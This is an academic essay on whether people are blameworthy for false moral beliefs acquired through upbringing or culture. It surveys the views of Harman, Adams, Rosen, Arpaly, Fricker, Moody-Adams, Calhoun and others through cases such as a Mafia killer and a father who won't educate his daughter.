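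One could reply that real people rarely meet conditions (c) and (d), and that we blame the Mafia killer because we doubt that he has thought about the matter honestly. Harman calls it "manifestly false" that people can reach such views only by handling their beliefs badly. She seems to be right about the campaigner, since many thoughtful people have held his view. The killer is a harder case, because it takes some effort to imagine a man who has reflected responsibly on whether he may shoot a shopkeeper and has decided that he may. We may blame him partly because we don't believe the description.

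Harman relies on the judgment that these people are to blame and does not offer independent proof of it. She proposes that people have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on what they do, however carefully they have managed their beliefs.

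## Are some beliefs blameworthy whatever their origin?

Robert Adams (1985), in *Involuntary Sins*, had already argued that people are to blame for many things they never chose, including some of their beliefs. His view offers a reply to the objection that a duty to believe moral truths seems to demand something nobody can do at will. For Adams, as for Harman, what a person believes about other people can be enough to make them blameworthy, however they came to believe it.

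### Faults that nobody chooses

Adams starts from a passage in Matthew's Gospel where Jesus says that anyone who is angry with his brother without cause is liable to judgment. Most people agree that unjust anger is a fault. But people don't control their anger the way they control whether they sit or stand. They can stay furious while trying hard to calm down, and a man who thinks his dignity calls for anger may be unable to feel it. So we must either stop blaming people for unjust anger or accept that they can be to blame for what they don't control. Adams accepts the second, and says the same of jealousy, contempt, ingratitude and corrupt beliefs.

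Adams's example of a quarrel challenges the idea that we blame angry people only for how they behave. One person behaves badly, and the other behaves almost perfectly because he is determined to be in the right. Adams thinks the self-righteous man may be just as much at fault. We don't think he should have behaved worse, so we must be blaming him for wanting so much to be above the other person, rather than for his choices.

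One might look for an earlier choice that makes a person to blame for their attitude. Adams tests this idea with someone who realises that they resent a woman who has made sacrifices for them. They may have treated her badly in the past, but only because they were already ungrateful. They never fought their ingratitude because they didn't know about it, and they didn't know because they cared more about thinking well of themselves than about the truth. They didn't choose that either. Rosen traces wrongs back to their causes in a similar way and concludes that people are blameless unless they did one of those earlier wrongs knowingly. Adams concludes that there is no need to look for an earlier wrong, because resenting someone for her generosity is bad enough.

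The example suits his purpose, because vanity explains the person's ignorance. The unquestioning father may have no such motive for failing to see that he is unfair to his daughter. But Adams also discusses a case in which the fault comes from schooling. Alan Donagan had argued that ignorance is culpable only if it results from negligence. He thought a graduate of Sandhurst or West Point who does not understand his duty to civilians is certainly to blame, but an officer who grew up in the Hitler Youth might not be.

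Adams disagrees. He says this officer's "evil beliefs are a part of who he is, morally", and that they make him a fitting object of reproach even if he never has a chance to act on them. If the officer is also a victim of his education, others should treat him with mercy, but he is still to blame.

Adams does not think that careful thought is an excuse either. He imagines a professional moralist who has spent a lifetime refining his principles and has sincerely arrived at a bizarre system that suits his dislike of other people. This man is not negligent, but Adams thinks he is plainly to blame for the inhumanity of his opinions. Cowards are not negligent either. They estimate dangers as carefully as brave people do, but fear makes them overestimate.

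A coward who overestimates a danger is blameworthy for that belief because it comes from fear. Someone who overestimated the same danger because of a faulty map would not be a coward. But Adams thinks that some beliefs are bad in themselves. In his view, believing that certain people lack rights is part of having contempt for them, and it is as bad as any other part. If he is right, the officer can be blameworthy without enjoying other people's suffering. The unquestioning father's warmth towards his daughter would not excuse him if he believes that her future counts for less than her brother's.

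Adams sets a limit, tentatively suggesting that people are responsible for a state of mind if it responds to data "rich enough" for them to appreciate the moral importance of what it concerns. Young children often lack such data, but the officer has them because he knows that civilians are human beings. Adams thinks this knowledge is enough even if nobody has told the officer that civilians have rights, and normally even if the officer has never met anyone from their ethnic group. But Adams makes an exception for some unjust social and economic systems, since people may need to know of a workable alternative before they can see the injustice.

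The unquestioning father could appeal to this exception if he has never heard of a place where girls stay at school. Through no fault of his own, he may be unable to imagine what his daughter would do with an education. But he doesn't need to imagine another society to see that she cares about her life as much as her brother cares about his. The exception might therefore excuse a mistake about what schooling is for, but not the belief that she deserves less than her brother.

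Adams does not think anyone should punish the officer for his beliefs alone. States, universities and clubs may punish only voluntary acts and omissions. Reproach is also a form of blame, but it takes no special authority, so children may reproach their parents. Rosen thought the daughters of the 1952 father in his example would have to forgive him. Adams's view allows them to reproach him first, though he thinks it would be vindictive to keep doing so if their father already reproached himself and was trying hard to change.

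### Caring about what matters

Nomy Arpaly's theory of blame offers a general explanation of such verdicts. As Harman sets it out, an act is blameworthy when it results from caring too little about what is morally significant. This is a version of the idea that blame responds to the quality of a person's will. Caring about morality can mean two things. A person may want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call caring *de dicto*. Or they may care about the things that in fact make acts right or wrong, such as whether somebody suffers, which is called caring *de re*. Arpaly thinks only this second kind counts when we blame someone.

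In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He doesn't do it, and thinks he is bad for it. Under Arpaly's theory, we can praise Huck if Jim's humanity moved him, even though he was not trying to do what was right. The Hitler Youth officer may be the opposite case, devoted to duty as he understands it but indifferent to the people he harms. His devotion would not count in his favour.

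Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, adds that Huck is also to blame for believing that he ought to turn Jim in. She thinks he either cares about Jim's humanity, but not fully, or has two conflicting attitudes. This is a severe verdict on a boy who grew up among slaveholders, but Huck has travelled with Jim and come to know him, so Adams would probably say he had rich enough data.

Angela Smith reaches similar conclusions by asking what people can answer for. Miller explains in *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History* that, on Smith's view, people are answerable for an attitude if it reflects their evaluative judgments. These judgments include any tendency, conscious or not, to treat something as important or unimportant. A cruel person, for example, does not treat the fact that an action will hurt someone as a reason to avoid it. Others can ask her to defend this judgment,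 however she came by it. She is blameworthy if the judgment also violates a moral norm.

On both theories, a false moral belief is no excuse when it is itself a case of caring too little or judging badly. But neither theory condemns everyone who agrees with a given statement. Arpaly and Smith can excuse a man who says girls need less school because he fears that studying will make them ill, and blame one who says it because he thinks a daughter's future matters less. The content that matters is therefore what a person thinks of other people, which an opinion about schools does not always reveal.

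### Harman's duty to believe

Arpaly's theory is about acts, and Harman extends it to beliefs. She thinks that believing an act is wrong because of the pain it causes is one way of caring about that pain, so failing to believe this can be a way of caring too little. She bases her proposed duty on this idea, but the duty does not cover every moral truth, since people are not to blame for having no opinion on a moral question that does not bear on their conduct.

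Rosen holds that a person who does wrong while thinking it permissible is to blame for the act only because they are to blame for the belief. Harman agrees that anyone to blame for such an act is also to blame for thinking it permissible. But she thinks that each is blameworthy in its own right, and for similar reasons.

Harman's man from the Mafia family knows that he is killing an innocent shopkeeper for money. He does it because he doesn't care enough about not killing innocent people, and that is why he is to blame for it. He also believes that the killing is right. Harman thinks that in believing this he treats the shopkeeper's life as unimportant, and that this attitude is blameworthy too. We can blame him for the belief without finding an earlier occasion on which he failed to ask a question, so Rosen's regress doesn't start.

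The killer might object that he did what he sincerely thought he ought to do. Harman answers with the story of Fred, whose trusted friend warns him that it would be deeply wrong to press a red button. Fred doesn't know what the button does. He shouldn't press it, but only because the warning suggests that something bad will happen, such as someone getting hurt. The killer already knows what his act will do to the shopkeeper. His moral opinion gives him no new information, so it cannot change what he ought to do.

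Harman calls her thoughtful campaigner against same-sex marriage Kurt, and compares him with Louis, a political operative who thinks the campaign is wrong but works for it because it pays well. Together they help to prevent Mark from marrying his partner. Harman concludes that Kurt is more blameworthy, even though Louis knows better. She thinks that Mark can resent both men for working to deny him his rights, but that he can also resent Kurt for thinking that his relationship is worth less than a heterosexual one.

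This is less convincing than what she says about the killer. Mark can also complain that Louis knew what the marriage was worth and helped to prevent it for a fee, a complaint he does not have against Kurt. Harman says she is not simply counting kinds of resentment, and that Kurt's belief justifies a great deal of it. But she gives little reason to reconsider to someone who resents Louis's cynicism more. Even if Louis is worse, Kurt may still be to blame, and that is all she needs to reject Rosen's excuse.

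In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (2019), Harman adds the case of Dawn, who grew up believing that lying is never permissible. Her friend Ethan hides upstairs from a man who wants to beat him up. When the man asks whether Ethan is there, Dawn says yes, although she could easily have sent the man away. Harman thinks Dawn is clearly to blame and that Ethan is right to resent her.

But Dawn doesn't rank anyone beneath anyone else, and she would tell the truth even if she suffered for it. If she is to blame, it is for giving too little weight to her friend's safety. Upbringing helps to explain both her belief and the Mafia killer's, yet she seems easier to excuse, even allowing for the difference between a beating and a murder. One reason may be that his belief expresses contempt for outsiders, while hers is only a mistake about what respect requires.

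### Evidence and luck

Harman argues that ordinary life gives people enough evidence to see a truth even when everyone around them rejects it. This is meant to answer the objection that it seems unfair to blame them for missing it. The killer knows from his own pain that pain is bad, and from his own plans why it matters to stay alive. People also learn from how they feel when others treat them well or badly.

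She draws an unusual conclusion about moral advice. If an experienced colleague tells you that it would be wrong to fail a struggling student, you may come to know this just by taking your colleague's word for it. But if your elders teach you something false about morality, she argues, you are never justified in believing it, because your own experience provides too much evidence against it.

Harman calls this proposal speculative. One objection is that upbringing also affects how people experience things. A child whose parents belong to the Ku Klux Klan may feel moral horror at the thought of helping the people they hate. Harman replies that people from racist or sexist cultures sometimes have epiphanies on their own, so the truth must be available to them, even if it is hard to find. But a few people seeing a truth doesn't show that everyone else had enough evidence for it.

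Harman concedes more in her second reply, where she says that cultures with false moral views always teach false factual beliefs too, such as that one sex is more intelligent than the other. She allows that such beliefs can justify a false moral belief that would be true if the facts were as the person thinks. So the unquestioning father may have an excuse on her own view if his elders taught him that girls cannot learn much. She adds that some of these factual beliefs are blameworthy too, and that some would not justify unequal treatment even if they were true. But if cultures always teach both kinds of error, few people who inherit a bad belief will be ignorant of morality alone, so her verdict on purely moral ignorance will settle few real cases by itself.

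Harman also thinks the killer is to blame for his beliefs, and for acting on them, even if the beliefs are justified. On her view he suffers from bad constitutive luck, because his circumstances have made him a bad person in some respects. In *Ethics is Hard!* she compares this with other kinds of luck, such as when only one of two equally selfish people ever faces a choice that leads him to do something terrible, or when only one of two drivers who have had a glass of wine too many meets a child in the road.

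These comparisons only partly support Harman. Both drivers chose to drive after drinking, and the selfish man made his own choice, so luck affects only how much they are to blame for something they did. A boy born into a Mafia family has not yet done anything. Harman could say that he is to blame for what he later believes and does, not for where he was born. But someone who thinks his upbringing excuses him will deny that he is to blame for those beliefs. Harman insists that he could have realised the truth, but she does not make blame depend on this, because she thinks people are to blame for such beliefs simply by holding them.

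Adams answers the charge of unfairness differently. If a bad upbringing has left someone with bad motives and she fights them bravely, she may deserve as much credit overall as someone who never had them. She still deserves blame for the motives, but also praise for the struggle. This answer does not help the unquestioning father, who doesn't know he has anything to fight.

### Beliefs that wrong the people they are about

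So far, blame has depended on what a belief shows about the believer. Rima Basu argues that we can wrong other people just by what we believe about them. She thinks how we see people is part of our relationship with them. A daughter may feel hurt that her father believes she stole money from the cash register. Only wondering whether she did would be less objectionable, because believing it commits him to a view of her.

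*How can beliefs wrong* (2020) gives an example in which a belief's content seems to matter more than its origin. Believing that others are inferior because of their race or sex insults them, even if the believer respects all their rights and they never find out. On this view, a father who keeps his daughter in school only because the law requires it still wrongs her if he thinks she matters less than her brother.

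But he might wrong her without being blameworthy, like the nurse with the mislabelled bottle. If Basu is right, the daughter has a complaint against her father. Whether he is also to blame depends on a further claim, such as Harman's that the belief is a way of caring too little about her.

Enoch and Spectre's *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* begins with an example that seems to support Basu. You have been successfully fighting a drinking problem for months. At a reception, a colleague spills wine on your sleeve, and when you get home your partner smells it and believes that you are drinking again. The belief hurts you, apart from anything your partner says or does.

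Enoch and Spectre nevertheless deny that people do wrong just by believing things. One of their arguments concerns degrees of confidence. If your partner wrongs you by believing that you are drinking, they presumably also wrong you by thinking it ninety per cent likely. But reasonable people have some degree of confidence in many unflattering possibilities, and how much they should have depends on the evidence. Morality and good reasoning would then conflict all the time. Basu could answer that being ninety per cent confident, like wondering, does not commit your partner to anything, but few people would feel much better on learning that their partner was ninety per cent sure rather than certain.

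The hurt may also come from something other than the belief, such as your partner's decision to brood on the suspicion all evening instead of asking you about it. But your partner differs from a father who thinks that his daughter's future counts for less than his son's. Your partner has good evidence and does not think that you matter less than other people. Evidence can require someone to be fairly confident that you have been drinking, but it is hard to see what evidence could require the father's belief. If none could, we can condemn his belief without asking him to ignore evidence, and this argument does not excuse him.

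The philosopher Bratu objects on moral grounds, arguing that a moral obligation must be justifiable to the people it is supposed to bind. A duty to think differently may be hard to justify to someone who has never had reason to doubt his beliefs. Harman would say the father does have such reasons, because he knows his daughter.

### Bad without being blameworthy

Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, accuses Adams and Smith of failing to distinguish bad people from blameworthy ones. Phineas Gage was sober and hard-working until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, after which he became dissolute and antisocial. Levy thinks Gage became disagreeable but was not to blame for it. In Levy's view, people are to blame only for what they control, and they control something only if they know what they are doing.

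Adams had anticipated this charge. He finds it strange to say that one thinks poorly of a man for his thoroughly selfish motives but does not blame him, since thinking poorly of him in this way is already a form of unspoken blame. He and Levy may partly disagree about the word "blame", but they also disagree about whether a daughter makes a mistake if she resents a father who could not have known better, because Levy is asking when attitudes such as resentment are justified, even if nobody expresses them.

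Levy asks us to suppose that cutting plants harms them and that this is a moral reason not to do it. People who pick roses would then be acting badly, but surely nobody would blame them. This example doesn't test Harman's view, because rose-pickers don't know that plants can suffer harm, and Harman excuses people who are ignorant of facts. We would have to imagine people who know everything that happens to a rose when they cut it and are wrong only in thinking that it doesn't matter. Blaming them would still seem harsh. Harman would have to say that ordinary life gives them enough evidence that it matters, which is hard to believe about roses.

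Levy also thinks psychopaths cannot defy a moral demand they are unable to grasp, any more than a tsunami can. Harman is less sure that this excuses them. She compares two killers. One kills because he has the delusion that his victim is trying to kill him. The other is a psychopath who understands the situation perfectly and doesn't care. She thinks the first victim's family would be wrong to resent the killer, but the second victim's family would not.

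Unlike Gage or a psychopath, the unquestioning father already understands that a child's future is a reason to pay for school, since he acts on that reason for his son. Levy would require more than this to blame him. He says a person is guilty of cruelty only if they know that what they are doing is cruel, or are to blame for not knowing it. By the same standard, the father would have to know that his reason for educating his son applies to his daughter too. That would excuse much prejudice, because prejudiced people often fail to apply to some people a principle they accept for others.

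Smith argues that we can reasonably ask people to justify their attitudes. Levy replies that such demands are forward-looking. If we show a man with a racist upbringing the reasons against racism, he may become responsible for his attitude from then on, but it does not follow that he was responsible before. If Levy is right, the teacher's visit could make the informed father blameworthy for a belief that had been blameless until then.

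Smith also mentions that she once forgot a friend's birthday and felt she owed an apology, although she had not chosen to forget. Levy answers that people apologise for stepping on someone's foot in a crowded subway, to make clear that they meant no harm. That seems a fair reply about birthdays, but a father who apologised for having thought that his daughter mattered less could not say he had meant nothing by it.

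In a later reply to Levy, which Miller discusses, Smith argued that if we call people bad but not blameworthy, we treat them as passive victims of their own judgments and deny that they are moral agents. One case is Robert Harris, a murderer whose parents abused him from a very young age. Miller agrees that Harris was active in making his judgments, unlike someone with faulty hearing, but thinks a person can be answerable for a judgment without being blameworthy for it.

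### People made to have bad values

Simkulet (2014), in *In Control*, imagines scientists who grow a woman called Francine in a vat. They keep her unconscious until her body is fully developed, implant vicious character traits in her mind, and release her. When a situation triggers these traits, she acts viciously. Simkulet says Adams's view implies that she is blameworthy for this, a conclusion he finds absurd.

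Adams may not have to blame Francine. He holds people responsible only for states of mind that arise in response to rich enough data, and she has had no experience of other people when she leaves the vat. He also allows that his theory may need an exception for states of mind caused by things like hypnosis. She would be a harder case if she had lived among people for ten years and still despised them.

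Miller describes a man, Jason, who has devoted his life to charity because he cares about people in need. One night, neuroscientists secretly replace his values with a coherent new set but leave his memories intact. He wakes up believing that the world would be better without the "weaklings" he used to help, and concludes that he has finally seen the truth. For a year, nothing he experiences or thinks can change his mind.

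Jason's hostility reflects his own judgments, and he can give reasons for it, so he seems to meet Smith's conditions for blame. Miller thinks he is clearly not blameworthy the next morning, and would not be even after fifteen years if the scientists had made the values last that long. Miller concludes that Smith's account needs a condition about how people acquire their values.

Harry Frankfurt takes the opposite view: if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is responsible for the choices that result from it. He argues that circumstances outside our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether the cause is nature or a manipulator. Miller notes that people who hold this view can soften it by saying that Jason is to blame for having his new values but not for acquiring them, and that the scientists have seriously wronged him. Adams similarly called the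 Hitler Youth officer both a fitting object of reproach and a possible victim of his education.

Unlike what happened to Jason, an ordinary upbringing does not replace values that a person already had, and it usually leaves them able to learn from what they see. The unquestioning father's grandmother did not make it impossible for him to change his mind. The Hitler Youth is closer to the neuroscientists, because it set out to instil its values in children and keep other influences away. If that gives the officer a better excuse than a man who picked up the same beliefs from a newspaper as an adult, then blame does not depend only on what they believe.

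## Does blame depend on whether better views were available?

Some philosophers think blame depends less on where a belief came from or what it says than on whether the person had access to better views. They hold that someone is to blame for a false and harmful belief only if other people could reasonably have expected them to see that it was wrong. A boy in the Hitler Youth had few chances to hear anyone contradict his instructors, whereas a man who gets his opinions from a newspaper can buy a different newspaper.

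Zinn (2016), in *Culpability for Moral Ignorance and Reasonable Moral Expectations*, compares two American doctors who think it is morally acceptable to routinely sterilise mentally disabled people. In Zinn's view, a doctor practising in 1940 might not be to blame for thinking so, but one practising today certainly would be. Both hold the same belief, and each may have learned it from a respected teacher, but the doctor practising today could hardly avoid hearing the case against it.

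It is less clear that the better view was unavailable in 1940. Pope Pius XI had condemned eugenic sterilisation ten years earlier, so the doctor may have heard the objection and dismissed it as something only Catholics believed. A better view can be available to someone who understands the case for it, who knows only that some people hold it, or who has never heard of it but could work it out. The informed father has heard the case for educating girls. If the better view was available to the unquestioning father at all, it was because he could have worked it out by thinking about his own daughter.

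### Could a culture make people unable to know better?

Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1994 against what she calls the inability thesis, the claim that a culture can make its members unable to know that they are doing wrong, and that this excuses them. The usual example is the ancient slaveholder. Moody-Adams points out that the evidence for his inability is mostly that he and his neighbours did not question slavery, which does not show that they could not have. She thinks anyone who has learned a language can question the practices around them, because they can turn "there are slaves" into "there are no slaves". She also argues that a culture cannot do anything by itself and lasts only because people keep choosing to carry it on, and she holds those people responsible.

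Moody-Adams accepts that the truth may have been hard to see, and she would respond in a forgiving spirit to people who missed it, but she won't excuse them. Botting (2015), in *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions*, quotes her remark that denying an unimpaired person's wrongdoing is a way "to deny the humanity of the person in question".

Her own explanation is that people who profit from a practice prefer not to look into it, which is a form of Aquinas's affected ignorance. She describes a torturer who calls one of his methods "the parrot's swing", the head of a bank who insists on not hearing how it makes its profits, and a mother who doesn't ask how her son can afford the presents he gives her. But these people avoid learning facts, and the slaveholder already knows the facts, since the slaves live in his house. He would instead have to avoid the thought that their suffering counts against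 him, and it is harder to show that someone has been avoiding a thought.

Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility* (2001), replies that being able to form a sentence is not enough. Aristotle imagined a world without slaves, in which tools would do their work unprompted, but this did not help him see how a real society could manage without slavery. He also knew of objections to slavery and examined them, yet ended up defending some kinds of slavery more fully than most Greeks did. Benson thinks it at least as likely that Aristotle couldn't see that slavery was wrong as that he clung to his privileges. But people can investigate a question sincerely and still lean towards the answer that suits them, so Aristotle's efforts don't settle which explanation is right.

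A better example for Benson is a man born into slavery who largely accepts that slavery is legitimate. He gains little or nothing from this belief. He grew up thinking of himself as another person's equipment. Before he could criticise slavery, he would have to see it as an arrangement that people had made and could change, but everyone around him treats it as a fact of life. It is hard to believe he chose his ignorance.

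Benson then argues that the main issue is how hard the enslaved man's position made it for him to work out that slavery is wrong, not whether he was literally unable to. He may have had the mental ability, but it would still be unfair to demand that he do so. Benson adds that a culture's influence is usually patchy, so we can excuse someone for one belief while holding him responsible for the rest of what he thinks and does. This answers the charge that excusing the enslaved man denies his humanity. Benson also thinks Moody-Adams has confused forgiving people with excusing them. We forgive people who are to blame, often because they have apologised, whereas difficulty reduces how much blame they deserved in the first place.

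Botting questions Moody-Adams and Benson's shared assumption that blame for taking part in a practice depends on blame for not knowing that it is wrong. He thinks a slaveholder who believes slavery is wrong and one who sees no moral question are equally to blame for owning slaves, and that any failure to inquire is a separate fault. But if one slaveholder frees everyone as soon as somebody shows him that slavery is wrong, while another has known for years and frees nobody, most people would think worse of the second man for owning slaves, as well as for his hypocrisy.

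### Not wanting to know

Moody-Adams's explanation needs an account of what it is to be ignorant because one wants to be. The philosopher Jan Willem Wieland offers one. On his account, a person is willfully ignorant of something if these conditions hold:

- it implies that some conduct, their own or someone else's, is wrong;
- they should have considered it, and could have;
- they did not consider it, because doing so would have been inconvenient.

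The inconvenience can take different forms. Wieland's torturer wants to keep torturing. A university administrator who refuses to investigate a harassment complaint is protecting her own image and the university's. The mother may love her son and not want to learn that he deals drugs.

It is hard to see how anyone can choose to be ignorant, since choosing to avoid a truth seems to require some idea of what is being avoided, and someone who knows the truth doesn't seem ignorant. Kevin Lynch answers that such people suspect the truth without believing it. Wieland thinks they don't need to suspect it. Shoppers who care about factory workers often suspect that a cheap shirt comes from a sweatshop, while shoppers who don't care never think about it. It would be odd if only the first group were willfully ignorant, since both could look up the manufacturer equally easily.

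Wieland requires that the inconvenience actually cause the failure to look. A man who never answers the telephone because he hates telephones isn't willfully ignorant of the bad news a caller had for him. The father who leaves the room when the teacher arrives with her figures clearly is willfully ignorant. The unquestioning father's belief saves him school fees, but that makes him willfully ignorant only if the fees are part of the reason he never asked. If he would have been just as incurious had school been free, the saving is probably a coincidence. He may not know whether the fees influenced him, and his neighbours can only guess.

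Wieland leaves open whether willful ignorance is always blameworthy. Blame looks doubtful in some cases where the person lacks the suspicion that Lynch requires. Rosen would presumably excuse a father who avoided the question without realising it, because he never knowingly neglected to inquire. One could reply that such a father cared more about his money than about being fair to his daughter, even if he never noticed this about himself.

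### The schoolmaster

Miranda Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, considers how accessible a moral idea must be before we can blame someone for lacking it. She describes a schoolmaster of a few decades ago who regularly caned boys, in moderation and without pleasure. He wasn't deceiving himself, and may even have believed that it was good for them. Fricker thinks he did something morally bad, because he used violence on children, but that it would be wrong to blame him, because nearly everyone then regarded caning as part of proper discipline. In her view, we should hold people to the routine moral thinking of their own time and not blame them for lacking an insight that only exceptional people had reached.

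This excuse covers only ignorance with what she calls a structural cause, meaning a historical or cultural one, and not ignorance with a merely personal cause. A brutish schoolmaster today who can't see what everyone around him sees is still to blame. So is one who thinks beating is normal because adults beat him as a child, although his upbringing may reduce the blame and make his case tragic.

Fricker's rule can excuse one man but not another for a belief that both learned from their parents. Suppose two men were taught that daughters need less schooling, one in a village where everybody agrees and the other in a city where only his own family thought so. The rule excuses only the villager. The natural defence is that the city man has since met plenty of people who think otherwise. But this counts his later opportunities against him, and a city boy whose parents kept him away from outsiders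 might have had no more of these than the villager. Fricker admits that the line is vague. She asks whether a gang on a housing estate counts as a culture for a teenager who grows up there, and says this is itself a moral question without a clear answer.

Fricker also disagrees with Rosen about people who think carefully and get it wrong. She thinks they are still to blame for acting on a bad moral judgment, however conscientiously they reached it, if their culture did not keep them from a better view. So an informed father who gave the teacher a fair hearing is not excused if most people where he lives already agree with the teacher, but he probably is if no one else there does.

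Someone who reaches the exceptional insight loses the excuse. A colleague of the schoolmaster who recognised that caning was brutal and did it anyway is blameworthy, although the risk of losing his job might reduce the blame to almost nothing. This makes the most perceptive man in the staff room the only one we can blame, which may seem unfair. But a walker who alone notices a child struggling in a river also has a duty that the others on the path do not.

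Fricker proposes a milder response, moral-epistemic disappointment, for people who fall short without being blameworthy. Suppose the schoolmaster is still caning a few years later, when people are starting to listen to critics of the practice. His view is still routine, so she would not blame him, but he has shown a lack of moral imagination. After he retires, he might feel the same disappointment in himself. This feeling is weaker than self-blame but stronger than the agent-regret of a careful driver who injures someone, because the schoolmaster did fail at something.

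### Judging people of the past

Fricker was responding to Bernard Williams, who thought it absurd to pass judgment on everyone in history, like "Kant at the court of King Arthur". Williams held that we can properly call another way of life good or bad only if it is a real option for us, meaning that a group of us could adopt it in our actual circumstances without deceiving ourselves or losing touch with reality. Nobody can now live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so he thought it inappropriate to call their outlooks good or bad. He made an exception for justice, which he thought we could ask about in any society. He also thought we can always judge cultures that exist today, because they have to deal with one another.

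Fricker objects that this test rules out far more than Williams wanted. Hardly anyone today could sincerely adopt Victorian views about women and rank, yet Williams didn't claim that we can't judge the Victorians. A group of Western liberals also couldn't really take up the moral outlook of a Yemeni village. More fundamentally, she sees no reason why our ability to live as someone did should decide whether we may say that he acted badly. In *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, Gray (2024) defends Williams by reinterpreting what he meant by an outlook.

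Fricker's own rule lets us judge actions however distant they are, but limits whom we may blame. She thinks we may blame Henry VIII for having Anne Boleyn put to death, because many Tudors already thought it wrong to kill a disappointing wife, so he didn't need the insight of a later century. This seems right, and it shows that living in an earlier period doesn't by itself excuse anyone. We have to find out what people at the time were saying about particular practices.

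Botting reports an argument by Nigel Pleasants that we apply a double standard to past and present moral disagreements. We usually allow that contemporaries who disagree with us about a serious moral question may be reasonable, but we tend to treat the losing side of a past dispute as blind or dishonest. Pleasants thinks we should allow that the losing side may have been reasonable too. This is good advice about some disputes, but it won't excuse everyone on a losing side, since people can be dishonest even about a question that is still open.

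Williams thought that one purpose of blame is to change people. If you care about the respect of someone who blames you, you may come to see a reason you had not recognised. Blame cannot change Henry VIII, because he is dead. Fricker answers that blame can also help us understand a past we have inherited. But if changing people is the main purpose, it might sometimes be right to reproach the living even when they could not have known better.

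### Reproach where nobody knows better

Cheshire Calhoun argued for something like this in 1989, writing about what she calls abnormal moral contexts, in which a practice is wrong but this is not yet common knowledge. Her examples come from the treatment of women. Many of the men who kept such practices going had no unusual flaw of character, which makes it hard to say that each of them was to blame. But if we excuse everyone who does what is normal, the practice will continue to look normal, and other men will have the same excuse for it.

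Calhoun concluded that our entitlement to reproach people in such a context does not depend on whether they are individually blameworthy. *Relating Responsibly* summarises her view as saying that holding an oppressor responsible is either justified or has a point, but not both. It is justified if he should have known better. If he could not have, it may still have a point, because by reproaching him we tell him and everyone listening that the practice is wrong.

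The unquestioning father might complain that this makes an example of him. Parents similarly scold a toddler for pulling the cat's tail, though nobody thinks the toddler deserves to suffer for it. But an adult may reasonably want to know whether people think he is guilty or are only teaching him. Tracy Isaacs, another critic whom Botting discusses, would rather start a conversation with such people. If they then ignore the evidence they are shown, their ignorance is affected and we can blame them. On her proposal, the teacher should talk to the father before anybody reproaches him. This is fairer to him but slower, and the delay matters because his daughter is growing up.

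### What people learn to notice

Moody-Adams and Harman both think that ordinary people can see past their upbringing if they reflect. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *Moral ignorance and the social nature of responsible agency*, doubts that individuals can do this on their own. He is the same Rudy who held the forgetful surgeon directly responsible, so he does not excuse people easily.

Rudy-Hiller starts from the fact that people have to interpret principles such as the Golden Rule before they can apply them. Every society develops what Barbara Herman called rules of moral salience, which are mostly unspoken guidelines about who counts, which injuries matter, and what it takes to show respect. Children learn these rules early, and the rules affect both what people notice and what they conclude. Someone may therefore know all the facts that make an act wrong without seeing them as evidence that it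 is wrong.

Rudy-Hiller's main example is sexual harassment. Before the term existed, men in positions of power made advances to women who worked for them. The men could see that the women were uncomfortable, heard them say no, and knew they could dismiss them. Many still thought of it as flirting, and the women themselves often lacked a way to describe what was happening to them. Rudy-Hiller thinks people had to work together to discover that these familiar facts amounted to a serious wrong. He accepts that some men were avoiding the truth but denies that all of them were.

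Rudy-Hiller also draws on experiments by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who studied the culture of honour in the American South. A man working for the researchers bumped into male students in a corridor and insulted them. Southern students were more likely than northern ones to become angry, to behave aggressively afterwards, and to give a violent ending to a story about an insulted man. Their saliva also contained higher levels of hormones associated with stress and aggression. Rudy-Hiller takes this to suggest that upbringing shapes what strikes people as a reason for violence. The experiments show that an insult feels different to people from different places, but not that a southerner couldn't see that it is wrong to kill someone over one. Rudy-Hiller concludes only that a man raised in this culture has a less than ideal opportunity to avoid that wrong.

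For Rudy-Hiller, blame requires a fair opportunity to do better, and a person can have an opportunity that isn't fair. A man ordered to do something at gunpoint can refuse, but we excuse him if he obeys. Opportunities also come in degrees. A British slaveholder in the nineteenth century had a better chance of seeing that slavery was wrong than one in the eighteenth, because by then a powerful movement was campaigning against it. The earlier man still had some chance, since many people were already criticising slavery. Rudy-Hiller therefore rejects Fricker's idea that the routine thinking of the day sets the standard for blame, because a person may have a fair opportunity to learn from critics long before most people agree with them.

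He needs a standard for how much opportunity is enough, and he tentatively borrows one from Manuel Vargas, who thinks the purpose of blame is to make people better at responding to moral reasons. An opportunity is fair enough if blaming people in that situation would serve this purpose at least as well as not blaming them. This fits poorly with the rest of his argument. He criticises Arpaly and others for losing sight of what wrongdoers deserve, but on Vargas's test the unquestioning father could be blameworthy because blaming fathers like him does some good. That is closer to Calhoun's reason for reproaching him than to showing that he deserves it.

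### When most people share a vice

In *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance*, Mason and Wilson (2017) think philosophers have been too quick to excuse widespread ignorance. They suppose that the 1952 father in Rosen's example loves his daughter and wants only good for her. His decision not to pay for her education then doesn't by itself show ill will, so they think we should ask how he came to be wrong about her. Like FitzPatrick, they think vices such as arrogance and laziness can make ignorance blameworthy, but they apply this even to a man whose whole society agrees with him.

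Mason and Wilson set aside people who had no evidence at all and people who had plenty. In most cases of cultural ignorance there was some evidence, but it was scarce or hard to interpret. Whether we could reasonably expect an average person to see the truth in these cases depends on what "reasonably expect" means. Mason and Wilson point out that it can mean what we may fairly demand of people or what we would predict they will do. Perhaps most wealthy people fail in their duties to the poor, but we can predict this without thinking that it excuses them.

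Mason and Wilson argue that whether people are excused because the truth was hard to see depends on what made it hard. If a man can't see the truth because he is too arrogant to listen, his arrogance is what we blame him for. They also note that in most of these societies a few people did see the truth, so the culture cannot be the whole explanation. Those few may have cared more about truth or justice than about being comfortable. Many people like to think of themselves as infallible, prefer familiar beliefs, or want to agree with their friends. For someone who benefits from an unequal society, for instance, it is more comfortable to believe that criminals are bad by nature than that the society made them criminals.

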